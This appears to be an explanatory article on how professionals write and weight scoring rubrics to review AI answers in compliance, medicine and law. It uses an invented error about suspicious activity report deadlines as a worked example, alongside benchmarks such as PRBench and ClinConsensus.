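# Expert review of AI answers with scoring rubrics in medicine, law, finance, compliance and security

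## What expert review of AI answers involves

Expert review of AI answers is a form of quality control for language models that answer professional questions. The reviewers are qualified physicians, lawyers, financial analysts, compliance officers or security engineers. They read a model's answers and grade them against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. The organisation that runs the model uses the grades to decide whether the answers are good enough to rely on and, if they aren't, to find out what needs fixing.

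### From question to answer

Assistants in these fields often draw on a fixed collection of documents, called the corpus, such as regulations, treatment guidelines, contracts and internal policies. When a user asks a question, a search step called retrieval selects passages that seem relevant. The model writes its answer using those passages, the question and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the organisation's standing instructions, for example to answer only from the passages and to cite them.

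The same wrong answer can come from any of four faults. The corpus may lack the right document, retrieval may miss it, the system prompt may omit an important instruction, or the model may misread a passage it received.

In an invented example, a compliance officer at a US bank asks the bank's AI assistant how soon the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it has not identified a suspect. A SAR is the form banks use to report transactions that may involve crime to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

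The answer is in 31 CFR 1020.320, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online text of that section, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (current to 7 August 2026), gives the bank 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may call for a report. If the bank had identified no suspect by the date of detection, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of first detecting those facts. Where a violation needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, gives the same 30-day and 60-day limits in *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)*.

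If a bank first detects the facts on 7 December 2026, the ordinary deadline is 6 January 2027 and the outer limit is 5 February. Suppose the assistant replies, in a well-organized answer that cites the regulation, that the bank has 30 calendar days from initial detection and, because there is no suspect, a further 60 days to identify one. Both numbers appear in the rule, but the answer is wrong because the 60 days also run from initial detection. An officer who followed it could file as late as 7 March, 30 days past the limit. Under paragraph (g) of the same section, filing that late may violate the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports.

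### Why the grading needs experts

Anyone can mark a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, but most professional questions have no key. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 law and finance questions that 182 professionals drew from their own work and from what clients ask them. Some answers from the models of the time reached the correct conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which a comparison with a key would not catch. Legal questions are also difficult because the right answer often depends on facts the user has left out. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended legal tasks, the experts had to agree in advance what a good response looks like when context is missing, when the answer depends on the jurisdiction, or when a procedural deadline is close.

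Longer answers are harder to review because reviewers must check each extra sentence. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI answers to patients tend to be longer than physicians' answers, which makes them more thorough but less concise. Even the answer to the SAR question, which is about as close as a professional question gets to having an answer key, needs a starting date, a condition, a maximum and an exception for emergencies.

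Users without professional training catch some errors in AI answers but miss many. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians rated 150 AI answers to patients' questions, and laypeople then judged a selection of them alongside answers by doctors. The laypeople rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would tend to follow them. They could tell whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer only about half the time. The model in that study is long out of date, so its error rate doesn't show how often current systems are wrong, but a more recent study also found that people miss errors. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested 115 people on 15 short chatbot scenarios, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the scenario,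 between 11% and 36% of participants accepted the inaccurate advice as accurate. For two of the five, on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision, fewer than half recognised that the advice was wrong.

Accuracy was still the strongest predictor of trust in that survey, which suggests that laypeople do not simply believe whatever a chatbot writes. The survey is limited, though, because the researchers labelled the advice accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician, and participants only reported what they would do.

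People may not learn an assistant's weaknesses by working with it unless they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reasoning puzzles on physics, probability and logic. Participants discussed five puzzles with an assistant that argued every time for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly, going along with the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Puzzles differ from professional advice, but compliance officers lack this kind of feedback, since a bank may learn that it filed late only months afterwards, when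 an examiner looks. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who take legal advice from AI, concluded that they mostly do not verify the advice before acting and that they find it credible because of its form.

Expertise helps reviewers find errors, but a qualification alone does not make their grades dependable. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment. Three evaluators with different levels of experience checked the same 70 chatbot answers for factual errors. The expert found errors in 55.7% of the answers, the beginner in 45.7% and the evaluator with intermediate experience in 32.9%. Their agreement on which answers contained errors was too low to count as reliable.

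Experts can also miss errors that are common in language models. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers watched specialists assess answers about scholarly papers. The specialists were strict about numbers, tables and whether the system had used the right part of the paper, and most preferred that it admit it didn't know rather than give an unreliable answer. Yet they tended to overlook invented citations. According to the study, they didn't know that language models often invent citations, and they lacked the time to check references. A written criterion asking whether each cited document exists would at least remind them to check.

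### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics came from educational assessment. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recounts that the field already distinguished holistic rubrics, which give a single judgement quickly, from analytic rubrics, which score criteria separately and so show students what to improve. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, written in ordinary language and divided into units that a grader can check independently. Along with holistic and analytic rubrics, it takes a third kind from educational assessment, the atomic rubric, which consists of yes-or-no statements.

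With a holistic rubric, a reviewer reads the whole SAR answer and gives it one overall mark, perhaps two out of five. This is quick, and it is enough to show whether this month's version of the assistant does better than last month's. But the mark gives the system's maintainers almost nothing to act on, because a two for a wrong deadline looks the same as a two for a rambling style. Rankings built from users' preferences between pairs of answers have the same weakness. Akyürek and colleagues object that such rankings are noisy and coarse, and make it hard to tell what a model can and cannot do.

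An analytic rubric asks for a rating on each of several dimensions. One set, in *RubricRAG* (2026), consists of accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. The SAR answer would score poorly on accuracy and well on communication. Maintainers can use ratings from a few hundred questions to decide what to investigate. If accuracy is fine but completeness is poor, for example, retrieval may be delivering too few passages. The ratings do not identify the missing fact, however, and reviewers may interpret a "three for completeness" differently.

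An atomic rubric breaks the expected answer into separate propositions, and the reviewer marks each as met or not met. For the SAR question these might include:

- The answer gives 30 calendar days from initial detection as the ordinary deadline.
- The answer allows no more than 30 further days to identify a suspect.
- The answer gives 60 days from initial detection as the limit in every case.

The invented answer meets the first criterion and fails the other two. A maintainer who sees those marks can check the retrieved passages for the sentence about the 60-day limit. Criteria this specific take more work than five general dimensions that serve for every question, because they must be written separately for each question. The professionals behind PRBench wrote between 10 and 30 for each. *RubricRAG* also tried an intermediate approach, a set of 37 criteria that each applied to many similar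 questions.

Some evidence suggests that scoring each criterion separately makes an AI system easier to fix. In *Autorubric* (2026), a process that used the pass rate on each criterion to revise an AI agent's instructions raised the agent's score from 0.47 to 0.85. The agent wrote peer reviews, and software did the grading, so the gain may not be as large in a bank or a hospital. The reasoning probably still applies there, because a single overall score can show that one version is better than another but doesn't directly show which requirement failed.

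An answer can meet many of the criteria in an atomic rubric and still be wrong. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test by Ruan and colleagues (2025) on long expert texts in nine domains. On average, models covered more than two thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. Similarly, if the rubric for the SAR answer also had criteria for citing the regulation, explaining what a SAR is, mentioning the telephone call and writing clearly, the answer might meet most of them and still cause the bank to miss its deadline. Experts therefore give criteria unequal weights and treat some as critical, so that failing one of these makes the whole answer unacceptable.

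In practice, rubrics often mix these types. PRBench's criteria are yes-or-no statements, but each belongs to a category, such as financial accuracy or handling uncertainty, so a maintainer can also read the results by dimension. Chen and colleagues list PRBench as analytic.

### The review cycle

Grading is one step in a loop, which runs in this order:

1. **Write the criteria.** Experts set down what an answer to each question must contain and what it must avoid. For the SAR question they would work from the regulation itself and note the date of the text they used.
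2. **Grade the answers.** Reviewers mark the assistant's answers against the criteria. An automated grader, a language model that does the marking, may take over part of this.
3. **Settle disagreements.** One reviewer might read "a further 60 days" as a clumsy reference to the overall limit and let it pass, while another fails it. A procedure known as adjudication decides the mark, and may show that the criterion needs rewording.
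4. **Find the cause.** Maintainers trace the failed criterion back through the model's answer, the system prompt and the retrieved passages to the corpus. Perhaps retrieval delivered the sentence on the extension and cut off the one on the limit.
5. **Change the system.** The repair should fit the cause. A stricter system prompt will not supply a sentence that retrieval never delivered.
6. **Test again.** The assistant answers the SAR question once more, along with other questions that the change might have upset.

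After that the loop starts over, partly because repairs have side effects and partly because correct answers change. For example, on 24 November 2026 FinCEN postponed a batch of filing deadlines after a disruption to Secure Data Transfer Mode, the service through which many institutions submit reports in bulk. Constantin (2026) reported in *FinCEN hack* that institutions which used the service as of 18 November have until 30 December to file reports due between 18 November and 29 December. A day later four federal banking agencies promised not to act against banks for reporting failures covered by the postponement, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026).

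The hypothetical bank's report is due on 6 January at the earliest, which is outside that window, so the ordinary rule applies. If the bank had used the bulk service and detected the same facts on 9 November, its deadline would have moved from 9 December to 30 December. An assistant that quoted the regulation word for word would then have given the officer the wrong date, and a reviewer using criteria written in August would have passed the answer.

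## How experts write and weight the criteria

PRBench shows in detail how professionals write a rubric for a single question. Scale AI, which sells training and test data to AI developers, released it in November 2025, and Akyürek and colleagues published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Its rubrics contain 19,356 criteria, about 18 per question. The law professionals held a JD (the US law degree) or a foreign equivalent, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, the CFA charter for investment professionals, or at least six years' experience.

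### From a question to a list of criteria

In PRBench, each expert writes both the question and its rubric, on a topic in their own field. About 30% of the questions come at the end of a conversation with a chatbot of up to ten turns, and in those cases the rubric covers only the final reply.

Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the experts to hint at the jurisdiction when it mattered. Without a jurisdiction, a reviewer in Texas and a reviewer in Ontario could mark the same legal answer differently and both be right. The word "bank" also matters in the SAR question, because other sections of the federal code set the reporting rules for casinos and securities brokers.

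The expert then lists what a very good answer would contain and avoid. Each item becomes a statement about the answer, with a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. In one of PRBench's sample questions, New Hampshire has charged a man with felony wiretapping for filming a police officer. The rubric gives +10 for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision on recording the police, and a negative weight for mentioning another case, *State v. Gerring*.

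Every PRBench criterion describes something an answer might contain, whether wanted or unwanted, so that an answer can't earn points just for leaving something out. If a rubric on suspicious activity reports gave +10 for "The answer does not suggest telling the customer about the report", an assistant that replied "I don't know" would earn ten points. With the criterion "The answer suggests telling the customer about the report", at −10, the same reply would score zero.

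### Rules for a good criterion

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts five rules. Each criterion must be correct, test only one thing, be objective enough for most readers to agree on the mark, and contain all the information a grader needs. The rubric as a whole must cover everything in a perfect answer without testing anything twice. The table applies these rules to the SAR question, using invented faults, and splits the last rule into two rows.

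| Rule | Faulty version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The answer gives a bank with no suspect 90 days from initial detection." | "The answer gives a bank with no suspect at most 60 calendar days from initial detection." |
| No overlap | One criterion for "no more than 30 further days" and another for "no more than 60 days in total" | One criterion for the extension and its limit |
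| Complete | A rubric that covers only the filing deadlines | The same rubric with a criterion for the telephone call in urgent cases |
| Atomic | "The answer gives the 30-day deadline and cites the regulation." | Two criteria, one for the deadline and one for the citation |
| Objective | "The answer gives sensible advice on record-keeping." | "The answer tells the bank to record the date of initial detection." |
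| Self-contained | "The answer gives the deadline in the current regulation." | "The answer gives 30 calendar days from initial detection as the ordinary deadline." |

The three atomic criteria listed for this question in the previous section broke the rule against overlap. One covered the 30-day extension and another the 60-day limit. Since the limit is the ordinary 30 days plus the extension, an assistant that misread the extension would lose points twice for one mistake.

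This mistake is easy to make, and it appears in PRBench's own samples. Four criteria in the wiretapping rubric, all labelled critically important, depend on whether the officer could expect his words to stay private. They cover the driveway, public places, the client's home and the state's consent rule. The four differ legally, but an answer that overlooked the privacy argument would probably fail all of them.

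The rule that a criterion should test only one thing is also hard to keep. A sample finance question is about how a bank should protect its liquidity, and one criterion gives +10 only if the answer names all four listed steps. An answer with three steps gets the same mark as an answer with none. The expert could fix this by splitting the criterion into four and dividing the ten points among them. Keeping each at +10 would make the list worth 40. Another criterion in the same rubric requires at least three numerical warning signs and gives examples. That seems reasonable, because a treasurer may need several warning signs but no particular ones.

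General criteria are harder to make self-contained. *HealthBench*, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, has led other researchers to look for shorter lists of criteria that they can reuse. The list in *Health-SCORE* (2026) includes the criterion that a response should follow the latest clinical guidelines for the condition. Because this criterion is meant for every disease, it cannot include the contents of each guideline, so reviewers have to find the guidelines before marking the response, and two reviewers may find different ones.

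Medical criteria also have to state the right degree of certainty. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians distinguished between findings that are "suggestive of" a disease and findings that are "diagnostic of" it. A criterion that demands a firm diagnosis when the evidence supports only a suspicion would reward overconfident answers.

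### Choosing the weights

PRBench's experts weight each criterion by first choosing one of six severity levels, and then a number within the range for that level.

| Severity level | Weight | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | It makes the answer clearly better, but the answer is acceptable without it |
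| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | It is a useful extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | It is a minor flaw or an irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | It is a significant error, but the answer is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | It makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

According to Akyürek and colleagues, this order encourages experts to think hierarchically and makes the weights less noisy. They offer this as a reason for the design rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible. With only a ten-point scale, two compliance officers could give the same criterion a six and an eight. They are more likely to agree on whether an answer that fails the criterion would still be acceptable, because they make that kind of judgement at work.

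The levels don't prevent every inconsistency. In the finance sample, two criteria labelled "important" have weights of +8 and +9, although the maximum for that level is +7. A simple software check would catch such errors.

*GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark that generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for having people set weights by hand without a transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. PRBench's levels partly meet this criticism because each weight implies how a missing item would affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues based their weights on clinical importance and the harm an error could do, and told their physicians to ignore the likely length of the matching passage in an answer. A bank could similarly write a short reason beside each weight, so that a later reviewer can challenge the reason as well as the number.

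### Checking the rubric

In PRBench, a second expert in the field reviews and edits each question and its rubric, and sends feedback to the expert who wrote them. Software then checks whether the criteria follow the drafting rules, and staff inspect a random sample by hand.

After data collection, Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who had not written a task to judge its criteria. The experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and wrote a short justification. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which is a good result. But with about 18 criteria per question, the average rubric still has roughly one disputed criterion.

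An expert who approves each item on a list may not notice what is missing from it, and may accept a criterion they would never have written. The percentage also does not show whether the experts would have chosen the same weights, or whether two reviewers would mark an answer the same way.

Another way to check a rubric is to see whether it ranks answers as its author would. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used this check on rubrics for an AI system that turns recordings of medical consultations into notes. For each case, a clinician compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. An automated grader used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

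Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Some of the failures may have had little to do with the rubric, since the two notes were sometimes nearly equal in quality. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". A passing rubric has only been shown to separate two particular notes. Still, the test takes little extra work once the expert has picked the two answers, and it can expose bad weights that nobody would notice by reading the criteria.

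### One set of criteria for every answer

Some organisations prefer a fixed rubric that reviewers can use on any answer. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) describe a recent one for health care in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. Their draft, based on 69 publications on how people evaluate AI in medicine, had six broad headings and a sliding scale from −10 to +10.

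A panel of 23 experts, including physicians, pharmacists, psychologists and administrators, then revised the draft over three rounds. They thought that some headings combined too many things. Safety, for example, shared a heading with completeness. The final version has ten domains:

- accuracy
- safety
- recognising uncertainty
- completeness
- clear communication
- empathy
- awareness of context
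- referencing
- following instructions
- avoiding coerciveness

The panel also replaced the sliding scale with four points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It left out a neutral option so that reviewers would have to either agree or disagree, and added "not applicable" for domains that don't fit the task. Reviewers start at the lowest rating and move up only if the answer meets the conditions for the next one, so the rating reflects the most serious fault in that domain. They explain the rating in a brief comment.

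The main advantage over PRBench's approach is that a bank could use such an instrument on live questions, most of which no expert has seen before. Fixed domains also remind reviewers to look for things that the author of a question-specific rubric might forget, such as manipulative language. And because every answer gets the same ten ratings, the bank can easily compare departments or months.

The disadvantage is that each reviewer has to work out the right answer. Under OMNI's instructions, reviewers must imagine what an expert would have written before they rate anything. Of the 15 clinicians who tried it, eight said they were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. In the SAR case, a reviewer who remembered the 60-day limit would rate the assistant low on accuracy, but one who had forgotten it might be misled by the same plausible wording that misled the officer. With a question-specific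 rubric, the author looks up the limit once and writes it into the rubric for every later reviewer.

Fixed domains also fit some tasks badly. When oncologists used OMNI to rate letters between doctors, they chose "not applicable" for more than half the ratings on referencing and on coerciveness. Nine of the 15 clinicians said some projects could leave out certain domains, and 12 saw value in optional extra ones. All 15 said they would use OMNI again or recommend it. This is weak evidence because they were all investigators on the study, as were the 23 panel members.

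*WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers on women's health, falls between these two designs. It applies the same 23 criteria to every answer and weights them by clinical severity. For example, the core clinical conclusion is worth six points and numerical precision five. Four to six experts also answered each question independently, which adds some of the question-specific knowledge that a fixed list lacks.

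Question-specific rubrics can favour long answers, which have more chances to satisfy a long list of positive criteria. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose by about 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every additional 1,000 characters. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the increase may not all be bias, but an organisation that wants short answers should probably include a criterion against padding.

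It seems sensible for the bank to use question-specific rubrics for questions that officers ask often or where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, and a general instrument for a sample of the rest.

### Expert opinion and published guidelines

Whatever the design, a rubric is open to the objection that its criteria only record what certain experts think. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion can turn regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into a standard. The risk is greatest in poorer countries, because local guidelines may differ and HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking criteria to specific versions of clinical guidelines, giving more weight to stronger evidence, and allowing local circumstances to override the general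 rule.

Experts may depend on guidelines more than this objection suggests. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations that medical professionals started. They could trace about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of medical practice have generally found that physicians' care matches the guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Physicians seem to follow guidelines more closely when they write criteria than when they treat patients.

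An outsider can find a supporting passage afterwards, but that doesn't fully answer Mutisya and colleagues' objection. A reviewer still can't tell from the rubric which document the physician had in mind, whether it applies to this patient, or whether it has since changed.

Fourteen clinicians at Chinese hospitals worked on the 6,411 criteria in a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. Every criterion that makes a medical claim is linked to a passage in a particular version of a document. The benchmark also records details such as the patient group, threshold and region to which the passage applies. The passages come from about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents, with priority given to current national or international guidelines.

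Software compares each criterion with its source and marks it as verified, lacking sufficient evidence, or based on a source that does not apply to the case. Physicians review each finding and resubmit the criterion until its evidence is complete. Checking whether the source applies is important because an accurate quotation can still be irrelevant, as when a rubric about a child quotes a threshold for adults.

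In principle, these links also let an organisation find every criterion that a revised guideline affects, but Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested this over successive versions. Their collection consists mostly of Chinese guidelines, and they acknowledge that an answer based on equivalent international guidance may have lost credit. A regional preference remains even when linking criteria to documents makes it visible.

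Guidelines can also be wrong for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure whose legs had swollen as a side effect of one drug. A second drug, which she took for the swelling, was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her physician stopped the first drug and reduced the second, which worked. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from published sources, gave a guideline-based plan that would have increased the second drug. A criterion copied from the guideline could have marked the physician's plan as wrong. Cases like this are why Mutisya and colleagues' provision for exceptions matters, and why Kaul and Khurshid would rather judge treatment advice by what happened to real patients.

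Compliance differs because the source is often binding law. A compliance officer may think a 60-day limit is too generous or too strict, but the limit still applies. The expert still has to judge which parts of the rule a good answer must mention, how much each is worth, and what practical advice to expect beyond the rule. A bank can therefore require a source for every legal statement in a rubric and label the rest as the expert's judgement.

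Even then, someone has to watch for changes published outside the regulation itself. Software that only checked for new versions of the regulation would have missed FinCEN's postponement of November 2026, which came in a separate notice.

### Criteria drafted by language models

Writing rubrics by hand is slow. According to *Health-SCORE*, HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. An obvious way to save time is to have a language model draft the criteria and an expert correct them, but there is less evidence on this than one might expect.

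The best cost figures come from Shah and colleagues. Their clinicians spent 919 hours, or 17.7 minutes for each rubric that passed the test with the best and worst notes. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric. A language model wrote rubrics for the same 823 cases at roughly $0.02 each. At those rates, rubrics for 300 questions would cost a bank about $8,850 with experts and $6 with a model. The bank's real cost would probably be higher because the clinicians' rubrics had a median of only five criteria and did not need links to legal sources.

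No clinician edited the two-cent rubrics, though, and they did not have to pass the test that the clinicians' rubrics did. Clinicians could start their own rubrics from a pre-filled draft, which is closer to having experts correct a model's draft, but the study does not report separate times or results for those who did.

To compare the rubrics, Shah and colleagues used each one to rank the same ten notes for a case. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the first four versions of the AI system, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more closely with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with rankings from the model's rubrics (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the model's rankings agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' did with each other, or slightly better (0.42 to 0.46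 against 0.38 to 0.43).

Most of that change came from a fall in agreement between the clinicians. The notes had improved, raising the median score from about 84% to 95%, and ten good notes are hard to rank. The model's agreement with the clinicians also rose a little. But as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasising different things. A model's rubric could rank ordinary notes well and still have no criterion for a rare, dangerous error. The study covered only one product, made by the company that funded the research.

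Chen and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which experts revised a model's draft rubric once and then used the result as the standard. People agreed with each other significantly more when they shared such a rubric. This supports sharing a rubric, but it doesn't show that a corrected draft is as good as a rubric an expert writes from scratch, or how much time correcting a draft saves.

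The main danger with drafts is that the model may make the same mistake as the assistant. If its draft also treats the SAR rule as allowing "a further 60 days", the criterion will reward the wrong answer. A hurried expert might approve that criterion for the same reason the officer would believe the answer. It would be safer for the expert to write the critical criteria from the source before looking at the draft, and to use the model mainly to suggest other criteria.

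### The rubric for the SAR question

The bank's expert works from the text of 31 CFR 1020.320 as of 7 August 2026 and writes five positive criteria and one negative one.

| Code | Criterion | Weight | Critical? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The answer gives 30 calendar days from initial detection as the ordinary deadline. | +10 | Yes | Regulation |
| C2 | The answer says that a bank with no identified suspect may extend the deadline, to at most 60 calendar days from initial detection. | +8 | Yes | Regulation |
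| C3 | The answer cites 31 CFR 1020.320. | +5 | No | The bank's system prompt |
| C4 | The answer says that urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, also require an immediate telephone call to law enforcement. | +4 | No | Regulation |
| C5 | The answer tells the bank to record the date of initial detection. | +3 | No | Expert's judgement |
| N1 | The answer suggests telling the customer about the report. | −10 | Yes | Regulation |

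C3 is fair only because the system prompt tells the assistant to cite its sources. Zhao and colleagues used criteria that required a model to state the relevant rule and name a source, but they did not ask for a source in their prompts. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing one. On average, models earned 0.165 of the available points on these criteria, compared with 0.366 on criteria for applying the evidence to the patient.

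C4 has a low weight because nothing in the officer's question suggests an emergency. If the officer had described ongoing money laundering, the telephone call would be the most urgent part of the answer, and the expert would make C4 critical. The expert includes C5, which does not come from the rule on filing deadlines, because both time limits run from the date of detection, and a bank that hasn't recorded that date will struggle to show that it filed on time.

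N1 belongs in a question about deadlines because an assistant trying to be helpful might suggest that the bank ask the customer to explain the transactions before reporting them, and mention the report when it asks. Paragraph (e) of the regulation forbids a bank from disclosing a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists.

The "critical" column is separate from the weights. PRBench has no equivalent, since it only adds and subtracts points. The expert marks a criterion as critical if relying on an answer that fails it could lead an officer to break the law. The weights alone would not protect the officer, because an answer that got the 60-day limit wrong but satisfied C1, C3, C4 and C5 would earn 22 points, more than the 18 earned by a short answer that gave both time limits correctly and nothing else.

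## What the rubrics test in each field

The critical criteria in the bank's rubric protect officers from breaking the law. A hospital's critical criteria would cover missed emergencies and dangerous drugs. The drafting rules are the same in every field, but the experts have to know which errors do the most harm and write criteria that catch them.

The scores below are for models released by spring 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The scores are therefore a better guide to which kinds of error to test for than to how well an assistant would do today.

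### Medicine

A medical answer can harm a patient by recommending the wrong drug or dose. It can also do harm by leaving something out, such as advice to go to hospital for chest pain or a question about which medicines the patient already takes.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, had Chinese physicians write 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. They settled on 30 after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. The physicians could draw on a shared bank of 73 general criteria, including these:

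- If the patient may need urgent care, the answer lists the warning symptoms at the start.
- The answer names the missing information it would need to be safe, but still gives whatever advice is already safe.
- The answer does not present a probable cause as certain.
- Advice on self-care says when to stop waiting and see a doctor.
- The answer does not send people to hospital for minor symptoms that will pass.

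The last one matters because an assistant could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by telling everyone to go to the emergency department.

In one case, a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has had chest tightness during exertion, and then chest pain with sweating at night. The criteria require the answer to treat this as an emergency even though the pain went away by itself. The answer should recommend an electrocardiogram and a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and ask for missing facts, such as whether he is short of breath. An answer that clearly explained how high blood pressure strains the heart but suggested an appointment next week could lead to his death.

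Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which met between 39.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 52.1% (GPT-5.2) of the criteria. On average, the models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria on each case's clinical content, and every model showed this gap. A hospital that graded answers only against general criteria would therefore probably overestimate its assistant.

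To find weak spots, the researchers used a stricter score that gives an answer no credit until it meets ten criteria. The models averaged 36.5% on extracting information from clinical documents, but only 17.8% on drug interactions and contraindications and 15.5% on interpreting images and pathology results. Low-scoring answers often lacked emergency warnings, limits on a drug's use, or a date for follow-up. In 160 cases, no model met ten criteria. One involved a cancer patient whose immunotherapy may have inflamed the lungs, and every model left out the specialist tests and how to manage that side effect.

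Average scores for patients' and professionals' questions were almost identical, but some models' scores varied with the intended reader. Baichuan M3 did better on patients' questions (31.0% against 25.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 on professionals' (28.0% against 25.2%). A hospital should therefore test an assistant on questions from the people who will use it.

These scores are low partly because Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which earlier models had met more than half the criteria. They also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded those answers, and the average one met about 10 of the 30 criteria, compared with 12 to 16 for the models. The comparison is rough because an automated grader marked the models' answers. It is also poor evidence that the models were safer, because a physician may write down only the few points that matter most.

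All 30 criteria count equally, so missing an emergency lowers the score no more than leaving out a lifestyle tip. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. A hospital that used these criteria would need to add weights and mark some criteria as critical.

An assistant that works inside a patient record system also needs criteria for its actions. For *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford turned real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into 100 tasks. The model has to search a patient's record, reach a decision, place orders and write a note. The tasks contain 670 checkpoints, each a criterion for an individual step.

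| Type of checkpoint | Example |
|---|---|
| Data retrieval | The model looked up the laboratory results and diagnoses it needed. |
| Clinical reasoning | The model calculated a stroke-risk score correctly from the patient's record. |
| Action execution | The model ordered a high-intensity statin in the correct dose range. |
| Documentation | The note gives the correct laboratory values and recommends nothing unsafe. |

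In May 2026, GPT-5.5 fully completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 32% on a single attempt. Across the 12 models, about half the failed checkpoints were for clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the top two models and found few wrong conclusions. More often the answer was broadly right but omitted a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Both models also wrote correct orders in their notes that they never placed.

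One failure by Claude Opus 4.6 combined several of these errors. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because long-term steroid eye treatment and opioids had suppressed the signal from her pituitary gland. Her adrenal glands still made aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure. The model diagnosed disease in the glands themselves, based on a high level of another hormone, renin. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone and can raise blood pressure, although her blood pressure was already high. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but didn't order one. The note would still have met a criterion that required only a mention of the referral.

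### Law

A legal answer can state the law correctly but for the wrong jurisdiction, apply the right law badly, or recommend a step after its deadline has passed. PRBench has separate categories for these problems. "Legal accuracy" covers choosing the right jurisdiction and stating its law correctly. "Application of law to the facts" covers what that law requires or permits in the user's situation, and "procedural correctness" covers deadlines, documents and local rules.

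The New Hampshire wiretapping question has criteria in each of these categories:

- **Legal accuracy:** +5 for noting that New Hampshire's wiretapping law differs from that of Massachusetts, where the leading case arose.
- **Application to the facts:** +7 for recognising that other people can often see a driveway and overhear a conversation there.
- **Procedure:** +9 for arguing that the court should dismiss the indictment if it does not allege a knowing state of mind.

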